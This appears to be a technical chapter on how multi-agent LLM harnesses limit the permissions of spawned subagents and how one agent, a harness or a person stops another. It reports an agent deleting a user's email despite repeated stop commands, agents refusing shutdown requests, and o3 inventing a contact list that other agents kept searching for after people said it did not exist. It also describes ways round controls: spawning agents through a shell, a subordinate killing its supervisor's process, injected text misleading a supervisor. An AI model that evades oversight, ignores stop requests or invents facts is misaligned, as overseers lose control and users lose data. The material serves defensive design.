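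1. At depth 0 the only agent is the root r, and G(r) ⊆ G(r).
2. Suppose every agent at depth n has a grant within G(r). An agent c at depth n + 1 has a creator p at depth n, so G(c) ⊆ G(p) ⊆ G(r).

An administrator can therefore read the root's row and know the most that any descendant could hold, however large the tree grows.

The new agent's channel to its creator is an exception to the formula. The creator has no channel to itself, so this channel can't come from the creator's own permissions. The creator also needs the right to halt the new agent, which it couldn't have held before that agent existed. The formula therefore works for permissions over things that already exist, such as files and tools, but the designer has to set separately what creators and new agents may do to each other.

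Attenuation doesn't limit the depth of the agent tree either. If permission to create agents is a yes or no, a parent that has it can pass it to every child, and each child can do the same indefinitely. A counter prevents this. An agent with a count of k may only create agents with a count of at most k − 1, and an agent at zero may create none. A parent must also divide its budget among its children, because five children that may each spend as much as their parent can together spend five times as much.

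#### A coordinator with no tools

The four-agent team has a more practical problem with attenuation. The coordinator has no tools, so any coder it creates has none either and can't open a file.

One solution is to record separately what an agent may use and what it may grant to other agents. The coordinator could then give a new coder a shell, while the harness blocked the coordinator's own shell commands. The coordinator could still tell the coder what to run, so this limits its direct actions but not its effective permissions.

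Alternatively, a person can write a template for each type of agent and let the coordinator choose among them. The induction then shows that a descendant can hold only permissions that the root holds or that some available template contains. An agent that can edit the templates can raise this bound, so the bound depends on how well the templates are protected.

### Undecidability and the take-grant model

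Working out who might eventually gain a permission is much harder without a rule like attenuation. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies an access matrix with a fixed list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

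The proof uses a matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the cells represent what is on the machine's tape, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right in question appears only if the machine reaches a particular state, and no algorithm can predict whether this will happen for every machine. The proof depends on creation because without it the matrix has a fixed size and a finite number of possible states. A program could in principle check them all, although this could take impractically long.

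The take-grant model has a few fixed rules instead of arbitrary commands. An agent with "take" over another may copy the other's rights, an agent with "grant" over another may give it rights, and any agent may create new agents. Lipton and Snyder (1977) showed that a program can decide whether an agent could obtain a right, and that the time this takes is proportional to the size of the graph of agents and rights. If every party is an active agent, one can obtain a right that another holds whenever a chain of take and grant links connects them, whichever way each link points.

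If agents can create other agents, two cooperating agents can pass rights in both directions even when only one may take from the other. Suppose y may take rights from x, but x has no power over y. Agent x creates a new agent n and keeps the "take" and "grant" rights over it. Then y takes from x the right to grant to n, and uses it to give n y's own right to a file. Finally, x takes the file right from n.

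With attenuation, no descendant can receive a permission outside the root agent's grant, and we can know this without searching through the system's possible future states. Attenuation doesn't solve the harder problem, because it doesn't show which descendants will receive the permissions inside that grant.

### Why the bound leaves out messages

Suppose the coordinator creates a summariser that has no tools, reads web pages and can write only to the coordinator. Its grant satisfies the formula. But the coordinator can message the researcher, the coder and the publisher, so the summariser's effective permissions, calculated as before, include all five of the team's tools. An injected sentence in its report could trigger a deployment.

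A weaker bound holds if new agents receive only their creator's channels and a channel back to the creator. A descendant can then reach only agents that the root can also reach, so its effective permissions stay within the root's. However, the coordinator's effective permissions already include every tool in the system. Attenuation limits what a new agent can do itself, but the designer still has to limit what its messages can trigger.

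### What children inherit besides permissions

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) gives the most detailed recent formal model of how LLM agents create other agents. An agent's capabilities can include spawning (creating) a child, delegating a task to it, killing it and communicating with other agents. Each new agent gets a role, a set of capabilities, a lifespan and a memory mode. The lifespan is either one bounded task or indefinite. The memory mode determines whether the child gets all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none. The model has no limit on spawning depth and no budget.

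Its rule for tools and other resources is

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

where ρ(b) is the role of agent b and τ gives the resources that the role allows. This limits a child by its role, not by its parent, so a parent with only web search could create a child with a shell without breaking the rule. Cai and colleagues forbid that only later, in a registry they propose as a defence.

They tested three open-source frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, and found four kinds of failure, though not every framework had all four:

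- A child received its parent's whole memory when its task needed only a little of it.
- A child received the framework's standard set of tools, whatever its role.
- A child kept working from an outdated copy of its parent's memory.
- A child could stop a sibling, which only their parent or the root should have been able to do.

All four failures occurred in a standard installation of OpenClaw. Cai and colleagues also reproduced them with models from five other vendors, so they attribute the failures to the framework rather than to any one model. The demonstrations show that the failures are possible, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use.

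Attenuation wouldn't prevent the memory failures. A complete copy of the parent's memory satisfies a subset rule because it contains nothing the parent lacks, but it includes any injected text the parent has read. If every new agent receives a complete copy, one injection into the root's memory reaches every agent created afterwards. Cleaning the parent's memory later doesn't clean the copies its children already have, and those children also miss any corrections the user has made since they were created.

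For permissions, Cai and colleagues propose a registry that fixes a child's tools and capabilities when its parent creates it, and then checks every use of them. Since nobody can change an entry afterwards, the registry also meets one of the conditions of the induction proof. Their own proof covers only the limit set by the role, not the rule about parents. For memory, they would label each part by sensitivity and pass on only the parts that the child's role allows it to see. Children would learn from a shared log which parts the parent had withdrawn. The memory scheme depends on correct labels, and they leave that problem for future work.

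### L3M: grants, loans and proofs

Amazon's L3M is a harness that checks attenuation each time an agent is created. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about the program.

To create a child agent, a parent sends the harness a request that specifies the child's grant. The harness checks the request against the parent's current grant, which is recorded in a ledger the parent can't edit. If any part of the request exceeds that grant, the harness refuses the whole request instead of trimming it to fit. Trimming would also satisfy attenuation, the rule that a child can't have more permissions than its parent, but the child might then start work without a tool it needs, whereas a refusal shows the parent that it has to change its plan.

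The right to create agents has three levels. At "off", an agent can't create children. At "drive", it can create children, but L3M retires them when the call that started them returns. At "persist", its children may continue after that call.

L3M represents permissions as tokens, which are values inside the program, not word fragments or passwords. When an agent starts, the harness makes one token for each permission the agent has been granted, such as a network token that lists the hosts it may contact. Every operation on files, the network or other agents requires the matching token. If an agent writes a new tool, the tool runs with the tokens the agent already holds. The tool can also create child agents, subject to the same token check.

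Budgets work as loans, counted in model calls. A parent with 100 calls that has used 10 could lend 30 to one child and 40 to another and keep 20. L3M refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left, and returns a retired child's loan to the parent. For one batch of loans, Eisenach and colleagues proved that

Σ limit(cᵢ) + available(p′) ≤ limit(p)

where the cᵢ are the new children, p is the parent before the loans and p′ is the parent afterwards. In the example, 30 + 40 + 20 = 90, which is within the original 100. The proof doesn't extend to a whole run, in which agents keep making and returning loans.

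#### What the proofs cover

Proofs checked in Lean show that a child's grant at creation never exceeds its parent's and that no agent can issue a grant to itself. Across the whole tree, the proofs show that a descendant's access stays within the root's stored grant plus the branches and mail addresses belonging to each of its ancestors. Eisenach and colleagues found that the root's stored grant alone fails as a bound one level down, because L3M gives a child access to its parent's own branches, the named lines of work in Git, where L3M keeps everything. The parent's stored grant doesn't list those branches, because an agent has them automatically. The connection back to the creator in the 2023 model raises the same difficulty, which L3M's designers had to state exactly for the machine-checked proof.

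Grants in L3M can also change after creation. The harness compares a later grant with the permissions of whoever issued it, which may be a grandparent. A grandparent with network access could give it to a grandchild whose parent has none. The grandchild would stay within the root's bound but exceed its parent's grant. A person may issue any grant, so the theorem doesn't cover trees in which a person has issued one.

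The proofs cover only individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks combine into a safe system but have not proved it, and L3M relies on its build process rather than a proof to prevent agents from forging tokens. Agents also complete fewer tasks under this design. A deceived agent can still misuse any permission it has been granted, and a parent may still believe a false report from its child.

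L3M can limit that last risk by creating a child that is weaker than its parent. An agent that has to learn something from an untrusted page can have a program hand the page to a new agent with an empty grant. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as the answer and treats anything else as "unclear", so this child, unlike the summariser, can't send its parent a sentence. The page can still mislead the child, and the answer can be wrong, but each call carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence to the parent, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more.

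### Limits in Claude Code

By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation and 20 subagents running at once. Subagents at the bottom layer don't get the Agent tool, which is used to create other agents. A fork at that layer still has the tool in its list, but calling it returns an error. Anthropic sets no limit on the total number of subagents created in a session.

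If each agent creates b children and the tree has d layers below the main conversation, the number of subagents is

b + b² + … + bᵈ

With five children per agent, three layers contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents, and two layers contain 30. With ten children per agent, three layers contain 1,110. The depth limit therefore still allows a very large tree.

The limit of 20 running agents prevents all 155 from running at once. If five first-layer agents wait for their children and still count as running, only 15 places remain for the second layer's 25 agents, and Claude Code rejects the other ten. But an agent frees its place when it finishes, so 20 places could accommodate 1,920 agents in eight hours if each ran for five minutes. A budget like L3M's directly limits the total number of model calls. With 1,000 calls, a root agent and its 155 descendants could make only about six each on average.

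The limit also has documented exceptions. Claude Code doesn't enforce it in sessions that use the ultracode setting. A fork that the user starts with the `/subtask` command counts toward the limit, but Claude Code never refuses it. A finished subagent that is restarted also counts, but Claude Code doesn't check the limit first. Teammates and agents in automated workflows have separate limits.

#### Types and permissions

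In Claude Code, a user can limit which types of agent an agent may create by naming them in its list of tools, as in `Agent(worker, researcher)`. This works only for an agent that runs the main conversation. Claude Code ignores the names in parentheses in a subagent's file, so a subagent with `Agent(researcher)` on its list can create any available type within the depth limit. To prevent this, the user can leave `Agent` off the subagent's list or block particular types in the settings.

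Claude Code doesn't follow strict attenuation. A subagent's file, which is a template in the sense described earlier, can connect the subagent to MCP servers that the main conversation can't use. It can also let the subagent edit files without asking, even when the main conversation has to ask. However, a subagent can skip all permission prompts only if the main conversation does too. Claude Code detects new or changed templates within seconds, so an agent that could write to the folder that holds them could create a template for its own future subagents, unless another rule protects the folder. Templates that come with plugins can't add MCP servers or change how a subagent asks for permission.

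Permission can also pass upwards. If a background subagent asks to do something and the user allows it for the rest of the session, the approval also applies to the main conversation. The user may have had one narrow task in mind, but other agents get the permission too.

### Limits in other coding agents

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found five that could explicitly create subagents. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, sets a maximum nesting depth for subagents and disables its tools for working with other agents at that depth. OpenCode offers a fixed set of specialists and restricts in code which tools each one can use. Its "plan" specialist can't use the editing tools on most files but keeps a shell, so it has the same gap as Anthropic's "safe-researcher".

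*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) covers newer versions and more commercial products. Nine of its eleven systems could run several agents, though one needed an extension to do so. The table compares six, and its limits for Claude Code come from Anthropic's documentation.

| System | Layers of subagents | Running at once | Where a child's tools come from |
|---|---|---|---|
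| Claude Code | 3 | 20 | Its file, or the main conversation's tools |
| Codex CLI | Set maximum | Several | The parent's tools, filtered |
| Hermes | 1, more with an "orchestrator" role | 3 | Tools the parent also has, minus six |
| OpenCode | 1, or unlimited if the user allows nesting | Several | Its type's rules and the parent's prohibitions |
| Mistral Vibe | 1 | 1 | Types marked for subagents |
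| Pi, with an extension | Unlimited | Pool of 4, maximum 8 | Its file |

Hermes comes closest to strict attenuation for tools. If a child requests tools that its parent lacks, Hermes removes them from the request, while L3M would refuse the request. OpenCode passes on the parent's prohibitions instead of its permissions. This has nearly the same effect in a system that allows whatever no rule forbids, but a child might be able to take some actions without asking when its parent would have to ask. Pi's extension takes the child's tools from the child's own file and doesn't compare them with the parent's.

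Codex also limits what a new agent receives from its parent's conversation. The parent can pass on the whole conversation or only the last few turns, and Codex removes intermediate tool calls and reasoning from the copy. Codex does this to save space, but it should also keep out the raw text of web pages the parent has read, unless the parent repeated that text in an answer.

These limits are mostly meant to control resource use, and there is little evidence for any particular number. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes a maximum of three levels, including the original agent, because the overhead of coordination may outweigh the benefits of specialisation in deeper trees. It also proposes stopping each child after 30 minutes, and estimates that creating a child is worthwhile when the subtask would take a single agent more than 15 minutes. It leaves open the problem of how to adapt limits to the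 task.

### Creating agents through a shell

A limit on the creation tool doesn't cover agents created in other ways. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), a parent agent writes a script with one entry for each subagent and runs it in its shell. The script starts all the subagents in parallel, and the parent sees only their combined output. The number of subagents depends on the size of the job, and the model provider's limit on tool calls per turn doesn't restrict it because the parent makes only one call. Codex has a supervised version, a tool that starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet file and limits how many run at once and for how long.

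Pi's core has no tool for creating agents. The extension that creates them starts more copies of Pi as ordinary programs, which any agent with a suitable shell could also do. A subagent that loses the Agent tool but keeps its shell may therefore still be able to create agents without the harness counting them or comparing their permissions with the parent's.

By the earlier test, the harness enforces a limit on creating agents only if it also controls access to a model, which every new agent needs. L3M's ordinary shell has no network connection, so a script run there can't call an outside model. If an agent's shell needs the network, the designer can keep model keys out of the agent's reach or give it a separate key with a low spending limit. The separate key wouldn't restrict what the extra agents do with their other tools, but they would stop when the money ran out.

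## Permission to stop another agent

In Talebirad and Nadiri's model, an agent that creates others needs the authority to stop them when they go wrong, but a designer can give this authority to any agent. To stop another agent, the agent with this authority sends it a signal, which can be an ordinary message. The recipient immediately stops its current operation and waits for instructions, either idle or doing a default task.

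They also suggest a supervisor agent that reads the main agent's recent activity. If the main agent is stuck in a loop or has strayed from its task, the supervisor halts it so that it can change course.

Halting in this model is therefore closer to interrupting an agent than to ending it. The definition does not remove the halted agent's memory or permissions, and a new message can start it working again. Someone who reads the "May halt" column in the four-agent team's table might reasonably expect a more permanent stop.

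### Four acts of stopping

Suppose the coordinator decides to stop the coder while it is running a long series of tests from its shell. Stopping the coder could mean any of four things.

| Act | Effect on the coder | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pause it | The harness stops calling its model until someone resumes it | The tests keep running |
| Cancel its current action | The tests end and the coder takes its next turn | The coder starts the same tests again |
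| End it | It takes no more turns | Its background commands and subagents keep running |
| Remove its permissions | The harness refuses its requests for files and the shell | It keeps running, spending money and sending messages |

Some frameworks provide these acts separately. OpenHands' *Pause and Resume* describes one call that suspends an agent and another that resumes it without losing state. AgentScope's *Interrupt Agent* describes how a developer can cancel an agent's work in the middle of a model response or a tool call. The framework keeps the conversation consistent so that the agent can continue from the next message. In Claude Code's agent teams, according to Anthropic, a user can press Escape while viewing a teammate's work to interrupt its current turn, or select the teammate and press x to stop it.

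Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that when someone revokes a permission during a long task, the change has to interrupt the agents at work. A harness that checks permissions only when a task begins would not apply the change to a task already under way. Even checking at every request doesn't stop a command that is already running, or invalidate a token that an outside service will accept until it expires.

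A framework written for the Australian government recommends that human reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back staged actions. Otherwise, reviewers may be able to approve what agents do but not intervene.

### Requests and forced stops

A designer also has to decide whether the agent can refuse to stop. A stop request is a message that the agent can ignore, while a forced stop takes effect whatever the agent's model outputs. Only the forced stop is enforced by the test used earlier for roles.

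The lead of a Claude Code team shuts down a teammate by sending it a request. The teammate either agrees and exits, or refuses and explains why. Refusing can be sensible, for example if the coder is halfway through reorganising a database and stopping would leave it unusable. In auto mode, an automatic classifier replaces permission prompts. It also reviews messages between agents and can block them, so a shutdown request may never reach the teammate. Even a teammate that agrees finishes its current model request or tool call first, which can make the shutdown slow. The user can stop a teammate without its agreement.

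Unix-like operating systems such as Linux and macOS have long had both kinds of stop for ordinary processes (running programs). The SIGTERM signal is a request to terminate, which a program can ignore or handle in its own way, for example by saving its files before it exits. No program can ignore or handle SIGKILL. The operating system ends the process, which gets no chance to save anything.

Operating-system signals usually can't stop a single LLM agent in a team. As Ke explains in *Quine* (2026), frameworks such as AutoGen and CrewAI typically run all their agents in one process, so killing it would end the whole team. Quine is a harness that gives each agent its own process, which keeps the conversation and runs the commands, while the language model runs elsewhere. Standard operating-system tools can therefore kill one agent or limit its resources without help from an agent framework.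 The model can't prevent this, because it produces output only when the process calls it.

Quine's agents also keep the same process number when they clear a conversation that has grown too long, so anyone who could stop an agent by number before can still do so afterward. In one trial, an agent cleared its conversation about 12 times while working through 279,000 tokens of text. Ke's trials were small demonstrations of delegation and long tasks, though, and didn't test how well stopping works.

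Asking an agent to stop gives it a chance to leave its work in a usable state, but only a forced stop guarantees that it stops. If the harness kills the coder between two related edits, the program may no longer run, and other agents may encounter the broken code before anyone repairs it. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, for example, the main agent has a tool for interrupting subagents, and they all share one set of files.

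A designer can combine the two by sending a request and forcing the stop after a time limit. With a limit of 30 seconds, the coder could finish its second edit and leave a note about what remains. But a coder following injected instructions could do a lot of damage in that time. At PocketOS, the agent's command destroyed the production data in nine seconds. To reduce this risk, the harness could remove every permission except sending a final report before it makes the request, or it could skip the request and force the stop immediately.

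### Messages that undo a stop

A stopped agent also has to stay stopped. In Claude Code, the main agent can stop a subagent with the TaskStop tool. According to Anthropic, a later message restarts that subagent once the stopped run has exited, and another subagent can send that message if it has the SendMessage tool.

Under similar rules in the four-agent team, the coordinator could halt the coder, and the researcher could restart the coder by sending its next report. The researcher would not need permission to halt agents and might not know that anyone had stopped the coder. Any agent with permission to message another could therefore also undo a halt on it.

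A stop by the user is stronger, because Claude Code rejects any message Claude then sends to the subagent and reports that the agent was cancelled. The user can still resume the subagent by typing into its transcript while its row remains on the screen, normally for 30 seconds.

Restarting the software doesn't necessarily stop an agent. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, subagents interrupted by a server restart can resume automatically, but those that someone explicitly stopped stay stopped. OpenClaw also checks that a stop request applies to the run the user chose. If a new run has replaced that one, the new run needs its own stop request.

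### Two agents that may halt each other

Talebirad and Nadiri's definition allows two agents to be on each other's lists of agents they may halt. Suppose the coder and the publisher may halt each other, so that either can prevent a bad release. If the coder starts following injected instructions, the publisher should stop it, but the coder may stop the publisher first. The outcome depends on which halt signal arrives first, regardless of which agent is working properly. If each agent sends its signal before the other's arrives, both halt and wait until somebody else sends them instructions.

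A harness can prevent two agents from halting each other by handling one request at a time and discarding any pending request from an agent it has just halted. Which agent keeps running then depends on timing. If the dispute is about something irreversible, such as a release, it makes more sense to pause both agents and ask a person, because a needless pause usually only delays the work.

A designer can forbid loops of halting permissions, such as one in which A may halt B, B may halt C and C may halt A, but then there will be at least one agent that no other agent may halt. To see why, suppose that every agent in a team has another that may halt it. Start with any agent, move to one that may halt it, then to one that may halt that one, and so on. Because the team is finite, this path must eventually return to an agent it has already passed, forming a loop.

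A team without such loops must therefore have an agent that no other agent may halt. In the four-agent team this is the coordinator, so the harness or a person must have the power to stop it, separate from the power to end the whole program.

### A supervisor that its subordinate can stop

The coder isn't allowed to halt the coordinator, but it has a shell. Unix normally lets a process send signals to other processes of the same user, so the coder could kill the coordinator if both ran as separate processes under one user account, as they could in Quine. The coordinator's process number isn't hard to find, because a simple shell command usually lists the running processes. In one of Ke's runs, an agent also saved its own children's process numbers in its notes. The designer can prevent this kind of kill by running each agent under a separate account or in a container that hides the other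 processes.

A subagent may also have more permission to stop other agents than its job needs, like the OpenClaw child that could stop its sibling. In Claude Code, Anthropic leaves the built-in TaskStop tool available to background subagents. A user who doesn't want a role to stop anything should check that its allowlist omits TaskStop.

A subordinate may also make its supervisor ineffective without halting it. The supervisor in the 2023 proposal reads the main agent's recent activity, so text injected into the main agent can reach the supervisor too. That text might lead the supervisor to conclude that nothing is wrong, or that an agent working properly should be halted.

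A turn limit can catch a simple loop without a second model. Claude Code lets a user set a maximum number of turns for a subagent, after which the harness stops it and returns its unfinished work marked as partial. The parent can resume the subagent if the work was going well. No argument from the agent can prevent the limit from stopping it, but a turn limit doesn't detect when an agent is making steady progress on the wrong task.

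Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A person eventually stepped in to end the search. A supervisor agent might have noticed the wasted effort, but it might also have believed in the list if it had relied on the same shared files.

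### An action that has already left

Suppose the publisher is emailing 1,000 customers one at a time, and the coordinator forces it to stop after 400. Stopping it prevents the remaining 600 emails from being sent but doesn't recall the first 400.

Message 401 is the hardest to deal with because the harness may have sent it to the email service without yet receiving an answer. Cancelling the tool call would only end the wait for that answer. The customer may get two emails if a replacement publisher starts again at 401, or none if it starts at 402, so the replacement first has to find out from the service what happened. After a server restart, OpenClaw subagents similarly check uncertain tool results before continuing.

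Changes on the company's own machines are easier to undo. Ke argues that agents need a way to reverse such changes without losing what they learned from a failed attempt. Restoring an old copy of everything, including the agent's memory, would erase those lessons. But restoring a copy can't unsend an email. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has made a commitment or sent data to another organisation, its owner can't reverse this alone and has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a contract or the law, all of which work much more slowly than agents do.

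The company can make some of these actions stoppable by delaying them. If the harness holds each email for ten minutes before sending it, a person or an agent with halting authority can cancel it in that time. The delay would suit a customer announcement better than an urgent security warning.

### A parent that ends while its subagents continue

Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone terminates a supervising agent but its subagents keep running unsupervised. They propose that interrupting a supervising agent should also interrupt its subagents, and that the supervising agent should signal them whenever it shuts down.

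That works for an orderly shutdown, but an agent that has crashed or received SIGKILL can't signal anyone. Killing a Unix process doesn't automatically kill the processes it started, so killing a parent in Quine could leave its children running. Something outside the parent therefore has to keep track of its descendants. Linux can group a process with everything it starts and kill the group, and L3M's harness can retire a whole subtree.

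When the harness stops a parent agent and its children, it is safer to remove the parent's permission to create agents first and then end the whole tree. If the harness ends the children first, the parent may detect that they failed and create replacements. If it ends the parent first and then fails itself, the children keep running as orphans. For any orphans that remain, Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum lifespan for each agent and caps on the number of subagents and the resources they use.

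By default, an OpenClaw agent can have five active children, and the tree can be five layers deep. That allows up to 3,905 ordinary subagents, far too many for a person to stop one by one. When a user explicitly stops a parent's run, OpenClaw cancels its children and all their descendants, including those still waiting to start. If it can't stop some of them, it reports an error, and its `/stop` command shows how many it stopped and how many it couldn't. Cleanup may still be unfinished when OpenClaw acknowledges the stop.

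But some ways of stopping an OpenClaw agent don't stop its children. The `chat.abort` call leaves them running unless the programmer specifies which run to stop. Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background also keep running. Children continue working, too, when their parent finishes normally or runs out of time. This makes sense when a child has a useful job of its own, but a parent that ran out of time may have been stuck, and its children may then be working on a task nobody needs.

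Claude Code prevents some orphans. When a teammate runs inside the lead's terminal, Anthropic doesn't let its subagents run in the background, since they couldn't outlive the lead's process. But when teammates have separate terminal panes, a terminal session can remain open after the Claude Code session ends, and the user has to close it by hand.

### An agent that kept going

Agents in real use have sometimes carried on despite instructions to stop, as in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to ask before acting, but in February 2026 it began deleting her messages without asking. Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to make room for more. Repeated commands to stop reportedly didn't work. According to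 Fortune (2026), Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

This is one user's account of one agent, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it does show why asking an agent to stop isn't enough. An agent most needs to be stopped when it has lost its instructions, misunderstood them or started following somebody else's, and it may then lose, misunderstand or disregard a request to stop as well. A dependable stop therefore has to work without the agent's consent.

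## Permission to end the whole program

In the four-agent team, only the person who started the program may end all of it. This is a problem if the team finishes its task, or starts emailing the wrong customers, while that person is asleep. A designer who wants agents to be able to end the program has to decide separately which agents may declare the task finished and which may stop everything because something is wrong.

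### Finishing and emergency stops

An agent has to know the state of all the work before it declares a task finished. If it is wrong, the program ends with work undone, as in the premature terminations that Cemri and colleagues counted. So it makes sense to give permission to end the program to one agent, or to a check in the harness. The coordinator is the natural choice in the four-agent team, because the other three agents report to it.

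An agent needs to see only one thing go wrong to raise an emergency, and any agent might see it. The publisher, for example, may be the first to find that a deployment is going to the wrong server, even though it can't judge whether the coder has fixed the flaw. More agents should be able to raise an alarm than to declare success, because a mistaken emergency stop usually just causes some delay, while a missed emergency can lead to the loss of a database. The coordinator shouldn't be the only agent that can raise an alarm, since it may be the one that has gone wrong.

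After a success, the harness can let agents deliver their reports and delete temporary files. In an emergency, it should stop them immediately and keep the files for whoever investigates. It also needs to record which kind of ending occurred, so that nobody mistakes an interrupted run for a completed one.

### A keyword that any agent can write

In the chocolate-counting game from AG2, the instructions tell all nine players to write "DONE!" once they have the total. The manager ends the chat when any message contains that word, regardless of capitalization or who wrote it. In the printed run, C2, an ordinary member of the third team, added up the three team totals and ended the game with the eleventh message. Its answer of 20 was correct, but as in the AutoGen notebook described earlier, any player could have ended the game by accident, for example by writing "we're not done!"

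In another AG2 example, a person ends the program by typing TERMINATE after reading the agents' summary.

### Conditions written in code

Microsoft's *Termination* describes eleven ready-made conditions for ending a run in the rebuilt AutoGen. They include a phrase in a message, a call to a particular tool, a reply from a particular agent, various limits, and an outside signal, such as one from a Stop button. Developers can combine conditions with AND or OR.

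Microsoft's examples use two agents, a writer that produces a haiku about Paris and a critic that reviews it. In one version the run ends when "APPROVE" appears in a message. Only the critic's instructions mention the word, but the writer could end the run by asking the critic to "please APPROVE this one". In a later version the critic has a tool called `approve`, which does nothing, and the run ends once the harness has executed it. Quoting the word has no effect, and the writer can't end the run this way because it doesn't have the tool, though the critic can still approve a bad poem.

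Keeping the keyword and using AND to also require a reply from the critic probably wouldn't work. Microsoft says that conditions keep their state during a run, so once the critic has replied, that condition would stay satisfied and the writer could end the run later by supplying the keyword.

In AutoGen's group chats, the harness checks termination conditions only after an agent has finished responding, and one response can include several tool calls. If the time limit is 60 seconds and an agent takes ten minutes to respond, the run lasts ten minutes. A Stop button that works through such a condition has the same delay. AutoGen can also cancel a run immediately through a separate mechanism, which is better in an emergency.

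A team can continue after a run ends. In Microsoft's first example, a limit of three messages, including the user's request, stopped the team before the writer could answer the critic. When the user started the team again, the writer carried on with its revision.

### Limits on turns, time and money

AG2's *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* gives two reasons to stop a process, which are that it is complete or that it has used enough resources. The harness can enforce a resource limit without giving any agent permission to end the program, so the limit still works when every agent is confused. But it may cut off a team that was one step from finishing.

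A limit on turns is a poor limit on money. Agents usually reread the conversation at each turn, so later turns cost more. In Microsoft's haiku example, the first reply took 30 tokens of input and the fifth took 279. If every turn adds m tokens to the conversation and each agent reads all of it, the total input over n turns is

m × n(n + 1) / 2

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole conversation every time, 20 turns use 210,000 input tokens and 40 turns use 820,000, nearly four times as many. A designer who cares about cost should limit tokens or spending directly, rather than turns. AutoGen has a token limit, but it relies on agents reporting their usage, so a time limit is also needed in case an agent reports nothing.

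### Claude Code's tool for ending a conversation

Claude Code has a tool called EndConversation, which works only when the main agent calls it. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude may use it as a last resort against sustained abuse, after a clear warning, or when a user asks for a demonstration and confirms. Claude may not use it just because a task is going badly. The tool serves neither of the purposes above, but it is still a permission to end a session.

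Subagents never get EndConversation, even if their file lists it. A fork can see the tool because it receives its parent's exact tools, but calling it from a fork doesn't end anything. This is an enforced limit by the earlier test, because the harness blocks the effect even when the agent knows the tool's name.

Users can't normally take the session-ending tool away from the main agent. Deny rules that name it have no effect while any other tool remains, and hooks don't run for it. Anthropic's reasons are that the tool can't read or change anything, and that a safeguard like this works only if the session can't switch it off. After Claude ends a session, the session stays locked even if the user resumes it. A script that tries to resume it gets an error, so it doesn't count the run as a success. The tool exists only in interactive terminal sessions with certain recent models, so developers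 who run unattended teams through Anthropic's SDK have to build their own way to end them.

### A person at the keyboard

A person can end a Claude Code session at any time, or keep the session and kill all its background subagents by pressing a key combination twice within three seconds. Requiring a second press guards against an accidental press, but not against a mistaken decision, because the same person makes both presses.

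Stopping the agents may leave something running. A shell command the main agent started in the background continues after its final answer, except in non-interactive runs, where the command ends shortly afterwards. Claude can also schedule prompts for later in a session, and resuming the session restores any that haven't expired. Anyone who ends a program in an emergency has to check for both background commands and scheduled prompts.

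People are also slower than agents. An agent can do serious damage in seconds, as happened at PocketOS, and the person responsible may be asleep. This is the main reason to let agents stop the program too.

### One vote or two

Suppose a team has ten agents and any of them may halt everything. In a run where nothing is wrong, each agent has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm. If the agents err independently, the chance that at least one of them stops the program is

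1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

If the harness waits for two votes, a single false alarm no longer matters, so its probability comes off as well:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ = 1.6%

Now suppose something is wrong and each of the ten agents has a 50% chance of noticing. If one vote is enough, the team stops the program unless all ten agents miss the fault, so the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%. If two votes are required, the team also fails when exactly one agent notices, and the chance drops to 98.9%. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

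| Votes required | Sound runs stopped | Faulty runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 94.5% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 82.8% |

The second vote looks like a bargain and the third much less so, but the choice also depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. If 5% of runs have a fault, then out of 1,000 runs the one-vote rule stops about 174 sound ones and the two-vote rule about 15. In exchange, the two-vote rule misses roughly one more fault in every 2,000 runs. The one-vote rule is therefore worth having only if a missed fault does more than about 320 times as much harm as a needless stop. That could easily be true of a deleted database, and it is unlikely to be true of a badly worded report. (The 2%, 50% and 5% are all invented. A designer would have to measure them.)

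Waiting for a second vote also lets the faulty agent keep working. The harness can prevent this by pausing the program at the first vote and ending it only at the second, or when a person confirms. With the same figures, about 18% of sound runs would still be interrupted, but most interruptions would be short if somebody is there to lift the pause.

### When all ten make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that the agents judge independently, which is doubtful if they run on the same model and read the same messages. A log entry that misleads one of them will probably mislead others.

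At the extreme, all ten agents always reach the same judgement. That judgement is still wrong in 2% of sound runs and right in 50% of faulty ones, so ten agents do no better than one. The middle column of the next table assumes that the agents share a judgement in half of all runs and judge independently in the rest.

| | Independent | Shared in half of runs | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound runs stopped, one vote | 18.3% | 10.1% | 2% |
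| Sound runs stopped, two votes | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2% |
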